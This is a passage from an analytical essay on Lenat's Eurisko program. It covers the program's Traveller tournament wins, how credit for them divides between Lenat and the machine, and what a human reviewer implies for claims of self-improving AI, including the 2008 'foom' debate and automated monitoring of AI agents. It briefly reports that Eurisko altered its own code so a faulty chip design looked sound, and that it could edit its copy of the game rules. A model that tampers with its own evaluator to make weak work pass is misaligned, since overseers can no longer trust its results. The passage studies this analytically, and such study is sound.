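This time Eurisko could reuse most of its general heuristics about the game, although many of its best designs and specific rules were now illegal or useless. Using the "nearly extreme" heuristic, it quickly designed a ship with practically no defense, which played a key part in the final fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armor. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made these much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before, and it won again. The last opponent resigned without firing a shot, which Lenat credits to the offensive ships.

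| | 1981 fleet | 1982 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum technology level | 12 | 13 |
| Speed of most ships | Slow | Very fast |
| Armor of most ships | Heavy | None |
| Large weapons | Very few | None |
| Ship that made the finalist resign | Unhittable lifeboat | Offensive ship with almost no defense |
| Full listing | Published | Not found |

Later accounts often mix up these fleets. Eurisko's main ships in 1981 were slower than most of their opponents, but a *Technology Review* article quoted in the 1981 tournament thread has it winning that year with "agile little spacecraft" that outmaneuvered lumbering battleships. jonoff, a commenter on Hacker News, noticed that Johnson's article also conflicts with one from 2009, in which Lenat recalls a swarm of small ships with no defense and no mobility. The lack of defense fits 1982 and the lack of mobility fits 1981, so he had apparently combined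 the two fleets after nearly thirty years. His 1983 paper is the better source, because he wrote it within about a year of both tournaments and it agrees with the published 1981 listing.

The 1982 win is harder to examine because neither Pete nor *Note to Self* could find a listing of the fleet. Players repeat a story that Eurisko's fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. A player in Pete's thread points out that the published rules contain nothing of the kind, so the tactic must have depended on a special tournament rule or a referee's decision. Lenat doesn't mention it in his 1983 paper.

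In that paper Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament. According to Johnson, the organizers then told him they would end the event if he entered and won again, and he did not enter.

### What the simulator decided without Lenat

The strongest argument for giving Eurisko credit is that, once Lenat had entered the Traveller rules, they determined whether a fleet won or lost, regardless of what he thought of it. He could still delete a heuristic about armor, for example, but that would not let energy guns penetrate the armor.

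Lenat also knew far less about Traveller than about mathematics. Nobody connected with the project had played the game or seen it played before the 1981 tournament, and there were no practice rounds. Lenat told Johnson that he had just talked to people about it. He could not have unconsciously built a route to the winning fleet into the program, as he might have done with arithmetic in AM, because he had no such fleet in mind.

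The starting fleet supports this because, unlike AM's definition of equality, it differed from the eventual result in almost every respect. The search went from 20 ships to 96 and from giant guns to small missiles. If Lenat's idea of a good fleet had controlled the outcome, Eurisko would probably have produced a better version of the fleet he gave it. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because other players filled gaps in the rules with their knowledge of real navies.

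The simulator may not have matched the published rules. Lenat wrote the units that specified the rules, and a mistake in them could have favored fleets that would fail in a real game. Eurisko could also modify units, including its own copy of the rules. In the chip-design work, it introduced a bug into its own code that made a faulty device look sound, and a similar change here could have made a weak fleet look strong.

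A simulator also needs tactics. A player in *CT Only* explains that calculating damage is easy, but someone has to decide each round which ships to put in the line of battle and which enemy ships to attack. Lenat doesn't describe how Eurisko's simulator made these choices. He probably wrote the method himself or left the choices very simple. If the battles were as tactically trivial as he says, a crude method would have been good enough, though another method might have favored somewhat different fleets.

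The tournament provided a check on all of this. Neither Lenat nor Eurisko could change its rules, and its referees had no reason to favor them. A serious error in the simulator would probably have shown up in the first battle, which the opponent fought almost to the end. The resignations are also some evidence, since at least two opponents made their own calculations before giving up. They had every reason to look for a flaw in Eurisko's fleet and evidently found none they could use.

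However, the simulator could test fleets only against other fleets that Eurisko had. A fleet that beat Eurisko's earlier designs wouldn't necessarily beat a stranger's, as the circular victories show. Lenat's starting fleet helped with this, though he may not have foreseen it, because it resembled the fleets that most of the other players would bring. Eurisko had in effect practiced against them from the beginning.

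The simulator also evaluated fleets rather than heuristics, so when a fleet won, Eurisko had to work out which heuristic deserved the credit. It could get this wrong, as when it attributed the energy gun's failure to range instead of armor. More battles could correct some of these errors, and Lenat's morning reviews corrected others. His judgment therefore influenced what Eurisko learned about design more than it influenced which fleet won any given battle.

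Researchers may soon be able to examine the simulator. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's archived files include some related to Traveller, and that another programmer has run Eurisko, almost unchanged, on a modern version of Interlisp. *eurisko lives*, a forum post from the year after Lenat's death, says the people working on the revival have promised to release the Traveller part as well. With a working copy, researchers could rerun the search from the same twenty ships without the morning reviews.

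## How the credit for the Traveller wins can be divided

In his paper on Eurisko, after describing his morning reviews, Lenat writes that the credit for the Traveller win "should be about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", though he thought it more significant that neither he nor the program could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the new designs and design rules and identified most of the important ones, while he picked out the others and corrected an occasional error.

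Forty percent seems low for Eurisko if, as this description suggests, the program invented everything new and spotted most of what mattered. Lenat doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. He may have been counting the work of entering the game, or thought the reviews mattered more than his description implies. He had already used the figure in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), which covers only the first tournament and puts the machine time at about 500 hours. When he repeated it in the later paper, the total had reached 1,300 hours and Eurisko had won again. The figure is therefore best read as a rough judgment about 1981.

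### What 60/40 would mean

Game theory has a standard way to divide the result of joint work, called the Shapley value. Suppose the parties join a project one at a time. How much each adds to the result depends on who has already joined. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining.

Let *l* be the chance that Lenat would have won alone and *e* the chance that Eurisko would have, and suppose that together they were certain to win. If Lenat joins first, he raises the chance of winning from 0 to *l*. If he joins second, he raises it from *e* to 1, which adds 1 − *e*. His share is the average of the two:

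Lenat's share = (1 + *l* − *e*)/2

If neither Lenat nor Eurisko could have won alone, *l* and *e* are both 0 and each gets exactly half the credit, regardless of how much work each did. Similarly, if a safe opens only with two keys, each key gets half the credit, even if one took an hour to cut and the other took a year.

For Lenat to get 60 percent of the credit, his chance of winning alone (*l*) must exceed Eurisko's (*e*) by 0.2. Eurisko could not begin until someone had entered the rules of the game, so 0 is a reasonable value for *e*. Lenat would then need a one-in-five chance of winning alone. That contradicts his statement that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, unless he meant only that neither was likely to.

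One in five also looks too high for a beginner. The starting fleet Lenat gave Eurisko resembled most of his opponents' fleets. If he had entered it and had an even chance in each of the tournament's six elimination rounds, he would have won one time in 64. To win one time in five, he would have needed a 76 percent chance in every round. With a chance of one in 64, the formula gives him 51 percent of the credit.

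The result also depends on what counts as a party. Lenat set up the task by entering the rules and a starting fleet, and he also reviewed the heuristics every morning. Suppose the setup, the reviews and Eurisko's search are three separate parties. No win is possible without both the setup and the search, and *q* is the chance that those two would have won without the reviews. The reviews then raise the chance of winning only when they are added last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so their share is (1 − *q*)/3. The setup and the search split the rest equally.

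| Chance of winning without reviews (*q*) | Setup | Eurisko's search | Reviews | Lenat's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row gives Lenat's 60/40 split and fits his statement that neither could have won alone. It would mean that Eurisko, once set up, had a 40 percent chance of winning with nobody reviewing its rules. Nothing suggests that Lenat had this calculation in mind. On the same facts, his share is 50 percent if he counts as one party and up to 67 percent if he counts as two, so his figure can't be checked until someone specifies the parties and estimates *q*.

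The meaning of "alone" matters even more. If Lenat has only paper and a pocket calculator, *l* is small, but it could be much larger if he has the same computer, a battle simulator and a simple search program in place of Eurisko. At *l* = 1, the two-party formula gives him all the credit.

### How much information each side supplied

Another approach is to compare how much information Lenat and the simulator each gave the search. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A battle has three possible results (a win for either side or a draw), so it supplies at most 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. It supplies less when one side is the favorite, for example about half a bit if one fleet has a 90 percent chance of winning and draws are impossible.

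Lenat didn't publish the number of rules he reviewed, so any estimate of the information his reviews supplied must use assumed numbers. If he looked at 100 new rules one morning and kept 10, he chose one of about 17 trillion possible sets. That choice could supply up to 44 bits of information, as much as 28 battles.

Over the whole month, however, the battles supplied more information than the morning reviews. Johnson's figure of 10,000 battles gives at most 16,000 bits. An abstract quoted in *Rules and Game Conventions*, a thread on a gaming forum, dates the fleet design to June 1981, which leaves time for about 30 morning reviews. At an assumed 44 bits each, the reviews come to about 1,300 bits, a twelfth of the maximum for the battles.

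The rules Lenat entered contain more information than both. He writes that each unit took about half a page to describe, so the 146 units fill about 73 pages. At an assumed 2,000 characters a page and one bit per character, that is 146,000 bits, nine times as much as the battles. But Traveller's publisher wrote those rules, so dividing the credit by bits would give most of it to a rulebook that every contestant had.

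Bits do not measure how useful information is. A battle between two hopeless fleets can supply as many bits as the one that showed the lifeboat could not be hit. If Lenat had deleted the ten best rules out of 100, his choice would have carried as much information as if he had kept only those ten. Information can also be redundant. If Eurisko would have dropped a bad rule the next night, Lenat's deletion saved only one night of machine time.

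Calculating the outcomes of the battles was one of the most valuable things the machine did, because nobody could have worked out 10,000 battles by hand in a month. Strictly speaking, the battles supplied no new information beyond the rolls of the dice, since the rules and the two fleets already determined the rest of each outcome. The value of Lenat's contribution, or of the machine's, depends on what would have happened without it.

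### Could someone have won without Eurisko?

The fleet that came second in 1981 is the best evidence that a person could have come close to Eurisko's design without the program. Lenat describes it as similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, with heavy armor, few large weapons and low agility. *Note to Self* adds that the ships were also fairly small, and argues that this fleet too would have beaten all the conventional ones. Nobody seems to have recorded the designer's name or method. He may have used a computer but presumably didn't have Eurisko, and he still found most of what made Eurisko's fleet strong.

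If Lenat had come up with the runner-up's design by himself, he would have had about an even chance against the runner-up and a good chance against everyone else. With *l* at about one half, the two-party formula gives him 75 percent of the credit. But one experienced player's success is weak evidence of what a beginner could have done in a month. Almost all the other entrants knew the game far better than Lenat did, yet they brought the conventional twenty large ships.

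A document from Lenat's files suggests that other players were finding similar strategies. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Doug Housman (1982) wrote that the winners in the first year of tournaments had been the "Rocks", not the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" many people expected, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. "Rocks" must refer to ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, like Eurisko's main class. Housman also mentioned games that had run for more than 400 turns without a result, so Lenat was not the only player to find that the rules permitted a stalemate.

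It is unclear how many tournaments Housman had in mind. The winners of the other two national events in 1981 had conventional fleets, so he may have been including smaller events, or generalizing from Lenat's win and the similar fleet in second place. If several players had won with asteroid fleets by the end of 1981, good players were able to come up with the main part of Eurisko's design.

The game designers' calculations are evidence on the other side. According to Lenat, they had built a detailed linear programming model of the game and concluded from computer runs that the best fleet was about 20 very large ships. Linear programming finds the best combination of quantities when costs, limits and benefits all grow in proportion to those quantities. The designers knew the rules better than anyone, but their design lost to Eurisko's fleet. Therefore, having a computer was not enough to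 find the winning design, at least with linear programming.

The linear model may have failed because its method didn't suit the game. Martin Rapier, a reader of *Note to Self*, comments that many of the game's charts for construction and combat were not linear. One extra ton or crew member, for example, could make a sudden difference under the rules for ship size and crew hits. A linear model can't represent such jumps unless it is extended. Eurisko's simulator applied the rules directly, so Eurisko could find designs that took advantage of the jumps. The linear model's failure shows the value of simulating battles, but it doesn't show that the simulator needed Eurisko's heuristics.

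Chris Hallquist made a similar point in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*. He suspected that the win revealed more about the game than about Eurisko, because Traveller might be easy to beat by simulating many battles on a computer. He proposed testing this by designing a fleet with publicly known machine learning methods. If they worked, the win could be explained without Eurisko; otherwise, there might have been something special about the program. Hallquist asked whether anyone had tried this, but none of the replies reported a result.

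One reply offers an even simpler explanation. The commenter supposed that a game of Traveller takes hours mostly because the players have to roll dice, look up results and record them. When computer versions of the board game Risk appeared in the 1980s, people could play many more games, and the value of controlling Australia early became much easier to see. By this argument, anyone with an automated version of Traveller would soon have noticed that many armored ships beat a few large ones.

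Some arithmetic suggests that a simple search could have improved the ship designs considerably. A program can improve a design by changing one parameter at a time, without searching all the combinations. With 50 parameters per ship and about ten values for each, there are about 450 such changes to a given design, and 10,000 battles would have allowed about 22 trials of each. The trends that Eurisko noticed first (more ships, more armor, smaller ships) are the kind that such a program would find.

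The lifeboat would have been harder to find, because a program that kept only winning fleets might have discarded the losing fleet that contained it. Lenat's heuristics for learning from unusual results therefore seem more important for the lifeboat than for the main fleet. Hallquist's explanation may account for most of Eurisko's wins in 1981, but not for the final, which the lifeboat decided.

### Doubts about the program and the second win

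Some readers doubted that Eurisko had done much of the design. A commenter on Hallquist's post thought that even 40 percent of the credit was probably too much for the program, because Lenat was promoting his software, and that it had only saved him tedious calculations. Others suspected that Eurisko had been an ordinary simulator and that Lenat had made all the judgments himself. Nobody could check while the code was unavailable. White_Flame notes that Lenat's papers avoided technical details and that there were few eyewitnesses.

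The Traveller magazine that published the 1981 fleet listing did not mention design by computer, according to a contributor to *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, a page of old messages about the game. The listing is good evidence that Lenat won with that fleet, but the claim that Eurisko designed it rests on Lenat's own account.

Skeptics have also argued that parts of Lenat's story conflict with the rules. For example, a fleet with no working weapons counted as beaten, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have held out forever. A possible answer is that the lifeboat was armed. Players usually take it to be the Wasp, which appears to have a battery of missiles in the published listing. But the listing also gives the Wasp a heavily armored hull, while Lenat describes the lifeboat as unarmored and purely defensive. Either the Wasp was a later version of the ship from the simulated battle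 or his description was inaccurate. Such an error would be a reason to be careful with details that only he reports, though it would not show that he misstated Eurisko's role.

The usual reply to the skeptics is that Lenat won again in 1982, under different rules. This makes luck a very poor explanation, since a player with an even chance in every round would win twelve in a row one time in 4,096. The second win also counts against the idea that Eurisko had found a single trick, because the two fleets were very different.

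The second win is less helpful for dividing the credit, because Lenat and Eurisko both took part in both years. Lenat was no longer a beginner in 1982, since he had attended a tournament, seen his opponents' fleets and spent weeks reading Eurisko's rules about the game. Eurisko, Lenat or both could have become better at designing fleets by then.

It is also uncertain how different the rules were and how long Lenat had to prepare. AnotherDilbert, a member of a Traveller forum, points out that the ban on drop tanks is not in the rulebook and resulted from Eurisko's win. But the ban was planned for 1983, when Lenat didn't compete. Pete found that accounts disagreed about whether the tournaments had rules beyond the printed ones, and guessed that there were none in 1981 and probably some in 1982.

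Eurisko may have had months to design its second winning fleet, because the surviving copy of Housman's draft in Lenat's directory has a file date of February 4, 1982, five months before the tournament. The final rules may have differed from the draft, but Lenat apparently had some idea of what might change. If Eurisko had instead designed the fleet in the week or so after the final rules came out, there would have been little time for reviews, and its general heuristics would deserve much of the credit.

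The machine time also suggests that Eurisko began well before the final rules appeared. The total rose by about 800 hours between Lenat's two accounts. A week has 168 hours, so five computers would have had to run almost without a break to do all this work in the last week, though some of it may have followed the tournament. The second win is therefore good evidence that Lenat and Eurisko could repeat their success, but much weaker evidence that the program adapted quickly with little help.

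### What the recovered files can show

The evidence improved in November 2023, when White_Flame followed up a remark in Lenat's thesis. On page 337, Lenat tells readers where to find AM on Stanford's computers and lists the files they would need "if you want to steal AM". Searching for "AM" returns too many results to be useful, so White_Flame searched for the file names and found the files in SAILDART, a public archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's files, along with Eurisko and the rest of Lenat's work from those years. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death, and in his last decades he had told people who asked about the programs that he kept no copy.

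A programmer called seveno4 has run Eurisko on modern Interlisp, and anyone can now repeat the run by following the short instructions that come with the published copy of Lenat's program. This rules out the most extreme doubt, that no working program ever existed.

The state of the Traveller material is much less certain. White_Flame found the Traveller files harder to separate from the rest than the AM files, and the headline of the announcement puts a question mark after "Traveller". At least one of the files, Housman's draft, is a text about the rules and not part of a program. The instructions for running Eurisko don't mention Traveller, and nobody appears to have published a run of the fleet design. Eurisko itself survives and works, but it remains to be shown that the surviving Traveller files include a complete simulator or the heuristics from 1981.

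If those heuristics survive, the files could help separate Lenat's contribution from the program's. Every unit records its creator, whether Lenat or a heuristic, and its time of creation. For machine-made units, the slot that holds this time also points to the task that produced them. Researchers could use these records to list the rules Lenat typed before the first battle and to order the machine-made rules night by night.

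The records would be less useful for measuring how much the reviews contributed. A unit keeps its initial rating even if its estimated value later changes, so researchers could see that a heuristic had gained or lost value. But Lenat describes no slot that records who made the change, so a reward from Lenat could look the same as one that Eurisko gave after a battle. It is also unclear whether the creator slot would change if Lenat rewrote a rule that the program had made.

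Deleted rules are the main evidence of what Lenat's judgment contributed, but they may have left no trace. Eurisko numbered many of its heuristics, such as H59 and H65, so gaps in the numbering might show how many are missing. The gaps wouldn't show what the missing rules contained, or who removed them, since Eurisko also deleted rules itself. Dated copies of the same file from successive days would be much more useful, because a rule that was there one evening and gone the next could be matched with the battles in between. Only a record of the session would show whether Lenat had removed it.

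Old programs can also mislead the people who revive them. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1955 and 1956, proved theorems in logic and is often called the first AI program. In *Executable Archaeology*, Jeff Shrager (2026) describes writing a new interpreter for its extinct programming language and running the program from a listing printed in 1963. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it. The original had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the 1963 listing was a rewritten version.

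Shrager's hardest errors didn't crash the program. It ran and proved trivial theorems but failed on simple ones it should have proved. A search program normally tries many steps and abandons some of them, so he found it difficult to tell a normal failure from the effect of a small bug. The same problem would affect a revival of the Traveller work. If Eurisko produced weak fleets today, the cause could be the lack of Lenat's reviews, a missing file or an error in the simulator. Researchers would first need to check the simulator against the published rules and battles worked out by hand.

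### The experiment that would settle it

The most informative test would compare runs of Eurisko with and without human reviews like Lenat's. Researchers would start Eurisko several times from the same 146 units, twenty-ship fleet and general heuristics, and give every run the same amount of machine time. In some runs a person would review the heuristics after every 12 hours of equivalent machine time, as Lenat did, and in the rest nobody would touch them.

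In a third group of runs, the computer would need to delete rules at random, in the same numbers and at the same intervals as the person. Deleting rules can help even if nobody chooses them well, because the remaining rules get more time and memory. If random deletion worked as well as the person's choices, the reviews would have helped mainly by freeing time and memory. If the person's runs did clearly better, the difference would measure the value of the person's judgment.

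A fourth group of runs could answer Hallquist. A simple program would change one parameter at a time and keep the changes that won more battles, using the same simulator but none of Eurisko's heuristics. Its success rate would be an estimate of *l*, if "Lenat alone" means Lenat with a computer and an ordinary search program. The success rate of the runs without reviews would be an estimate of *q*.

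Each group would need many runs, because Eurisko's first changes were random and a lucky accident like the lifeboat might happen in only some of them. That would have been impossible in 1981, when a single run took weeks, but modern computers make it practical. Shrager's complete run of the Logic Theorist takes a few seconds on a laptop, and he estimates it would have taken hours on the original machine.

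The researchers should also test the finished fleets in a separate simulator that Eurisko cannot modify, so that a run can't score well by exploiting an error in its own copy of the rules. The opponents could include conventional fleets, the published 1981 fleet, and that same fleet without its lifeboats as a rough substitute for the runner-up's. Otherwise a run could score well by beating only its own earlier fleets.

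It is too late to test Lenat's own judgment, and a substitute who has read about Eurisko would know that many small armored ships won in 1981 and could steer the program toward them by keeping the right rules. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing reviewers who don't know the story. They could also use the technology level that the rulebook set for 1983, since Lenat never entered a fleet at that level and there is no famous design to copy.

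Nobody appears to have run any part of this experiment, and its results could support quite different divisions of the credit. If the unattended runs won about 40 percent of the time and the simple search almost never did, the three-party calculation would give Lenat's 60/40 split. If the simple search won as often as Eurisko did, most of the program's share would go to the simulator, which Lenat had set up and which any competent search could have used.

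## What a human evaluator implies for claims of autonomous self-improvement

Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say what fleets Eurisko would have designed without Lenat's morning reviews. This matters for more than deciding who deserves credit, because people also cite Eurisko as a program that improved itself. Autonomous self-improvement means a system makes itself better at its task, or at improving itself, without human evaluation. Lenat supplied part of Eurisko's evaluation, so the tournament wins alone don't show that it could improve itself without him.

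### How much depends on the evaluator

AM and Eurisko generated changes and kept the ones that seemed good, as many recent systems do. How well such a system can improve is limited by how well its evaluator can tell good changes from bad ones. If the evaluator keeps good and bad changes at the same rate, the changes it keeps are on average no better than those it discards, even if the generator is excellent.

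Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the effect. Let *t* be the chance that the evaluator keeps a good change and *f* the chance that it keeps a bad one:

odds that a kept change is good = odds that a generated change is good × *t*/*f*

Lenat estimated that one in 500 generated chip designs was interesting, or odds of 1 to 499. If an evaluator is ten times as likely to keep a good design as a bad one, the odds among the designs it keeps rise to 10 to 499, so about 2 percent of them are good. With the same generator, about 17 percent are good if the evaluator is 100 times as likely to keep a good design as a bad one, and about 67 percent if it is 1,000 times as likely.

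If a program and then a person sort the same designs and their mistakes are independent, their ratios multiply. The table shows three ways to reach a combined ratio of 100.

| Program's ratio | Person's ratio | Good designs after both | Good designs after the program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 17% | 0.2% |

Someone who sees only the final collection can't tell which row describes how it was produced. In the top row the person contributes nothing, and in the bottom row the program chooses at random.

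Eurisko's contribution is harder to separate from Lenat's than the table suggests, because he reviewed the heuristics between runs. A heuristic he deleted could not produce bad designs in later runs. Eurisko's new candidates may have become much better over successive runs, and some of that improvement would have come from his deletions. Even a count of what the program proposed before each review would therefore partly reflect his judgment.

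A good result that Lenat and Eurisko produced together is compatible with a strong program, a weak one or something in between. Lenat's reviews may have done little except save time, so none of this shows that Eurisko could not improve without him.

The argument also applies more strongly to some human contributions than to others. Traveller's publisher wrote the rules that decided the battles but did not choose among Eurisko's designs. A test fixed in advance can support a claim of autonomous improvement, at least at whatever the test measures. A reviewer who looks at the results before deciding what to keep can respond to problems nobody foresaw, which the system may not be able to do for itself.

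### Three meanings of improvement

The claim that Eurisko improved itself can mean that it produced better outputs, such as fleets. It can also mean that it acquired better heuristics, which lead to better outputs for the same effort. Or it can mean that Eurisko got better at finding heuristics. Only this third kind of improvement would compound, because each useful heuristic would make the next easier to find.

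There is good evidence that Eurisko's outputs improved. It started from a conventional fleet and ended with one that beat experienced players, and a laboratory successfully made one of its chip designs. Lenat took part in both projects, so these results belong to both him and the program.

There is also fair evidence that Eurisko improved its heuristics. Lenat reports that in the simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko detected when improved animals with a change in one trait also tended to have a change in another. It then made later mutations of the first trait more likely to alter the second. One animal got thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. The simulated competition, not Lenat's taste, determined which animals survived.

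Eurisko's work on Lisp is another example. The program tried to generalize code by removing some of the conditions joined by AND, and the new code often failed. In Lisp, an early condition may check that a later one is safe to run, so removing it can cause an error. These errors gave Eurisko a signal that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it arrived at a rule that such removals are likely to work only when the conditions don't have to run in order.

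The Traveller heuristics are the best evidence that a lesson could be useful later, since Lenat says most of the general ones were still valid under the 1982 rules. But Lenat had already reviewed these heuristics. According to LessWrong, he also occasionally entered new ones during his morning checks. His own description mentions only deleting and rewarding, though it ends with "etc." If he did add some, he was generating candidates as well as judging them.

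The evidence is weakest for the claim that Eurisko got better at finding heuristics. It made some changes of the right kind, such as the rules it learned from H12's failed variant. In the chip work, the Parts slot filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device, and Eurisko divided it into narrower slots, such as those for gates and doped regions. Lenat considered this kind of change one of the most important things the program could do in the long run. He doesn't report whether Eurisko found good heuristics any faster afterward.

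Lenat published only totals for Eurisko's discoveries, so we can't tell whether the program made them faster over time. In mathematics, Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time trying to create heuristics and new types of slots. If that share held for all 500 hours, about 125 hours of work produced 11 heuristics and 7 types of slots, an average of one useful item every seven hours. If the program was getting better at finding them, this interval should have shrunk, for example from ten hours early on to four hours later.

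The hit rate for heuristics rose over the years, but people had started the redesign that led to the increase. Attributing the increase to Eurisko would require comparing its speed before and after a change it made itself, with people changing nothing else.

Improvement of this kind also takes the longest to test. Eurisko found that its heuristics took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. According to Lenat, this was because testing one heuristic might require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

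Each Traveller battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so testing one design rule with a dozen battles would take between 24 minutes and six hours. If testing a rule for finding design rules meant testing a dozen of the rules it produced, it would require 144 battles and take between about five hours and three days. A person could read the same rule and reject it in a minute. Human judgment therefore saves the most machine time on the most abstract rules, which are also the ones that matter most to a claim of self-improvement.

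### How a reviewer limits speed

A person in the loop also limits how much a faster computer can help. Lenat doesn't say how long he spent on his review after every 12 hours of machine time. If it took an hour, the full cycle was 13 hours, and a faster machine would shorten only the 12 hours of machine time.

| Machine speed | Machine time | Review | Full cycle | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
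| Original | 12 hours | 1 hour | 13 hours | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 1.2 hours | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 5.9 |
| 100 times faster | 0.12 hours | 1 hour | 1.12 hours | 11.6 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.012 hours | 1 hour | 1.012 hours | 12.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 13 |

A machine 100 times faster speeds up the cycle only 11.6 times, because the human review then takes up 89 percent of the cycle. Unless the review also gets faster, no machine can speed up the cycle more than 13 times.

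Even this assumes a reviewer who works day and night. If Lenat worked eight hours a day, he could complete about seven cycles a day with the machine 100 times faster, instead of one. A shorter review would raise the limit, which is (12 + *r*)/*r* for a review of *r* hours, or 73 for a review of ten minutes.

Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at the AI company Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as its model Claude wrote more of the company's code.

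A company can avoid the limit by reviewing a smaller share of the work or by having software do most of the reviewing. Anthropic does both when it monitors its research and engineering agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. Together these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one to two million.

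This system screens for dangerous behavior rather than poor research, but a company could filter research results in the same way. The reviewers would then no longer slow the process much, but they would see only the results the software selected, so the outcome would depend on how well it selected them.

### What Lenat thought a discovery program needed

Lenat's conditions for automated discovery give reasons to prefer that the machine do the evaluating. A discovery program has to generate, prune and evaluate candidates. Lenat accepted fields that had an algorithm (a fixed procedure that always gives the answer) for one or two of these jobs but not for all three, presumably because a field with all three would not need a discovery program.

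Traveller fits this description well. Simulated battles were close to an algorithm for evaluating fleets, while generating new fleets and pruning bad ideas took judgment. Lenat's deletions were mainly pruning. They kept Eurisko from spending time on heuristics he expected to fail, and the simulator evaluated the fleets that the remaining heuristics produced.

Lenat argued that a program also needs experiments or simulations. His example was exobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, which is almost unexplored but offers no experiments to run. A program could propose experiments in molecular genetics, which sounded more promising, but it was unclear how the program would learn the results or judge a half-finished hypothesis along the way. He thought a human expert could fill this kind of gap only imperfectly.

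Lenat nevertheless listed a good interface to a human expert among four things that might have kept AM's hit rate from falling, and he considered it one of the two most powerful and plausible. He thought it less useful for Eurisko because Traveller fleet design and three-dimensional chip design had no human experts yet. His own reviews of the Traveller heuristics fit this view, since he had never played the game and could check them only against the rules and general good sense.

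A program that tests its ideas in a simulator can discover only what the simulator's rules allow. Lenat's example was a Newtonian simulator, which could never lead to Einstein's laws. The Traveller work shows the same limit. By Lenat's account, Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the game's rules, and little of what it found would apply to real ships. A naval officer reviewing the designs would have rejected many that worked in the tournament but would have failed at sea.

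Replacing the human reviewer with a simulator makes it clearer that the program improved by itself, but the improvement may mean less outside the simulator. This trade-off is mild in mathematics, where axioms define the subject, and severe in fields where the available simulators are crude.

### Eurisko in the debate of 2008

Eurisko became an example in arguments about self-improving AI partly through a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson, which began on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether an AI that could improve itself might suddenly become far more capable than everything else, which Yudkowsky called going "foom". Their posts appear in a later collection by the two of them.

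In November 2008, Yudkowsky compared Eurisko with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler can speed itself up by processing its own code, but it then usually applies the same optimizations as before, only sooner. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. A 20 percent gain in speed would let it find further improvements, and the total gain would rise to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but never above 25 percent.

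In general, the gains form a geometric series. If each gain leads to another *k* times as large, and *k* is less than 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first. The compiler's *k* is 0.2, so its total gain is 1.25 times the first. If *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was a more serious candidate for self-improvement, because its heuristics could change the heuristics that produced new ones. He called it possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI built by then. But its progress stalled, and he concluded that access to one's own rules is not enough. In his view, Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He also mentioned that Lenat had helped prune the heuristics.

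Lenat's help makes Eurisko weaker evidence that a program can improve itself, but it makes the program's failure more informative. If Eurisko stalled even with Lenat pruning its rules, it would probably have stalled sooner alone, unless he often deleted good heuristics because he didn't understand them.

A small contribution to each cycle can also make a large difference to the total. Suppose *k* was 0.9 with Lenat's reviews and would have been 0.5 without them. The total gain would then be ten times the first gain with his reviews, but only twice the first gain without them. Nobody measured *k* for Eurisko, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a joint system could look close to runaway improvement in this way even if the program alone was far from it.

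Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation. As Hanson understood it, Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers overrated the importance of an AI program's design, and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat therefore turned to Cyc, a project in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought that anyone who considered Eurisko the best system of its kind should take its author's lesson seriously. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his earlier essays. Hanson took their main points to be that researchers had wasted time on older kinds of logic and that a word in a program lacks the machinery behind a word in a mind, and he doubted that Lenat would disagree.

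LessWrong's account of Eurisko supports Hanson on the history. It describes the program as greatly limited by the need to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for each new domain. If this is right, Eurisko's reliance on people for knowledge as well as evaluation limited its growth, and better evaluation alone would not have removed the limit.

The stall is also weaker evidence than either side assumed. In his 1983 paper, Lenat still reported growing success and planned more work on chips. A project can end because its author finds something he likes better, and nobody reran Eurisko on a faster machine to see whether it would go further. One reader of the debate asked whether people had tried and failed to build a better Eurisko or had never tried, and these would support very different conclusions.

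### The case for human evaluation

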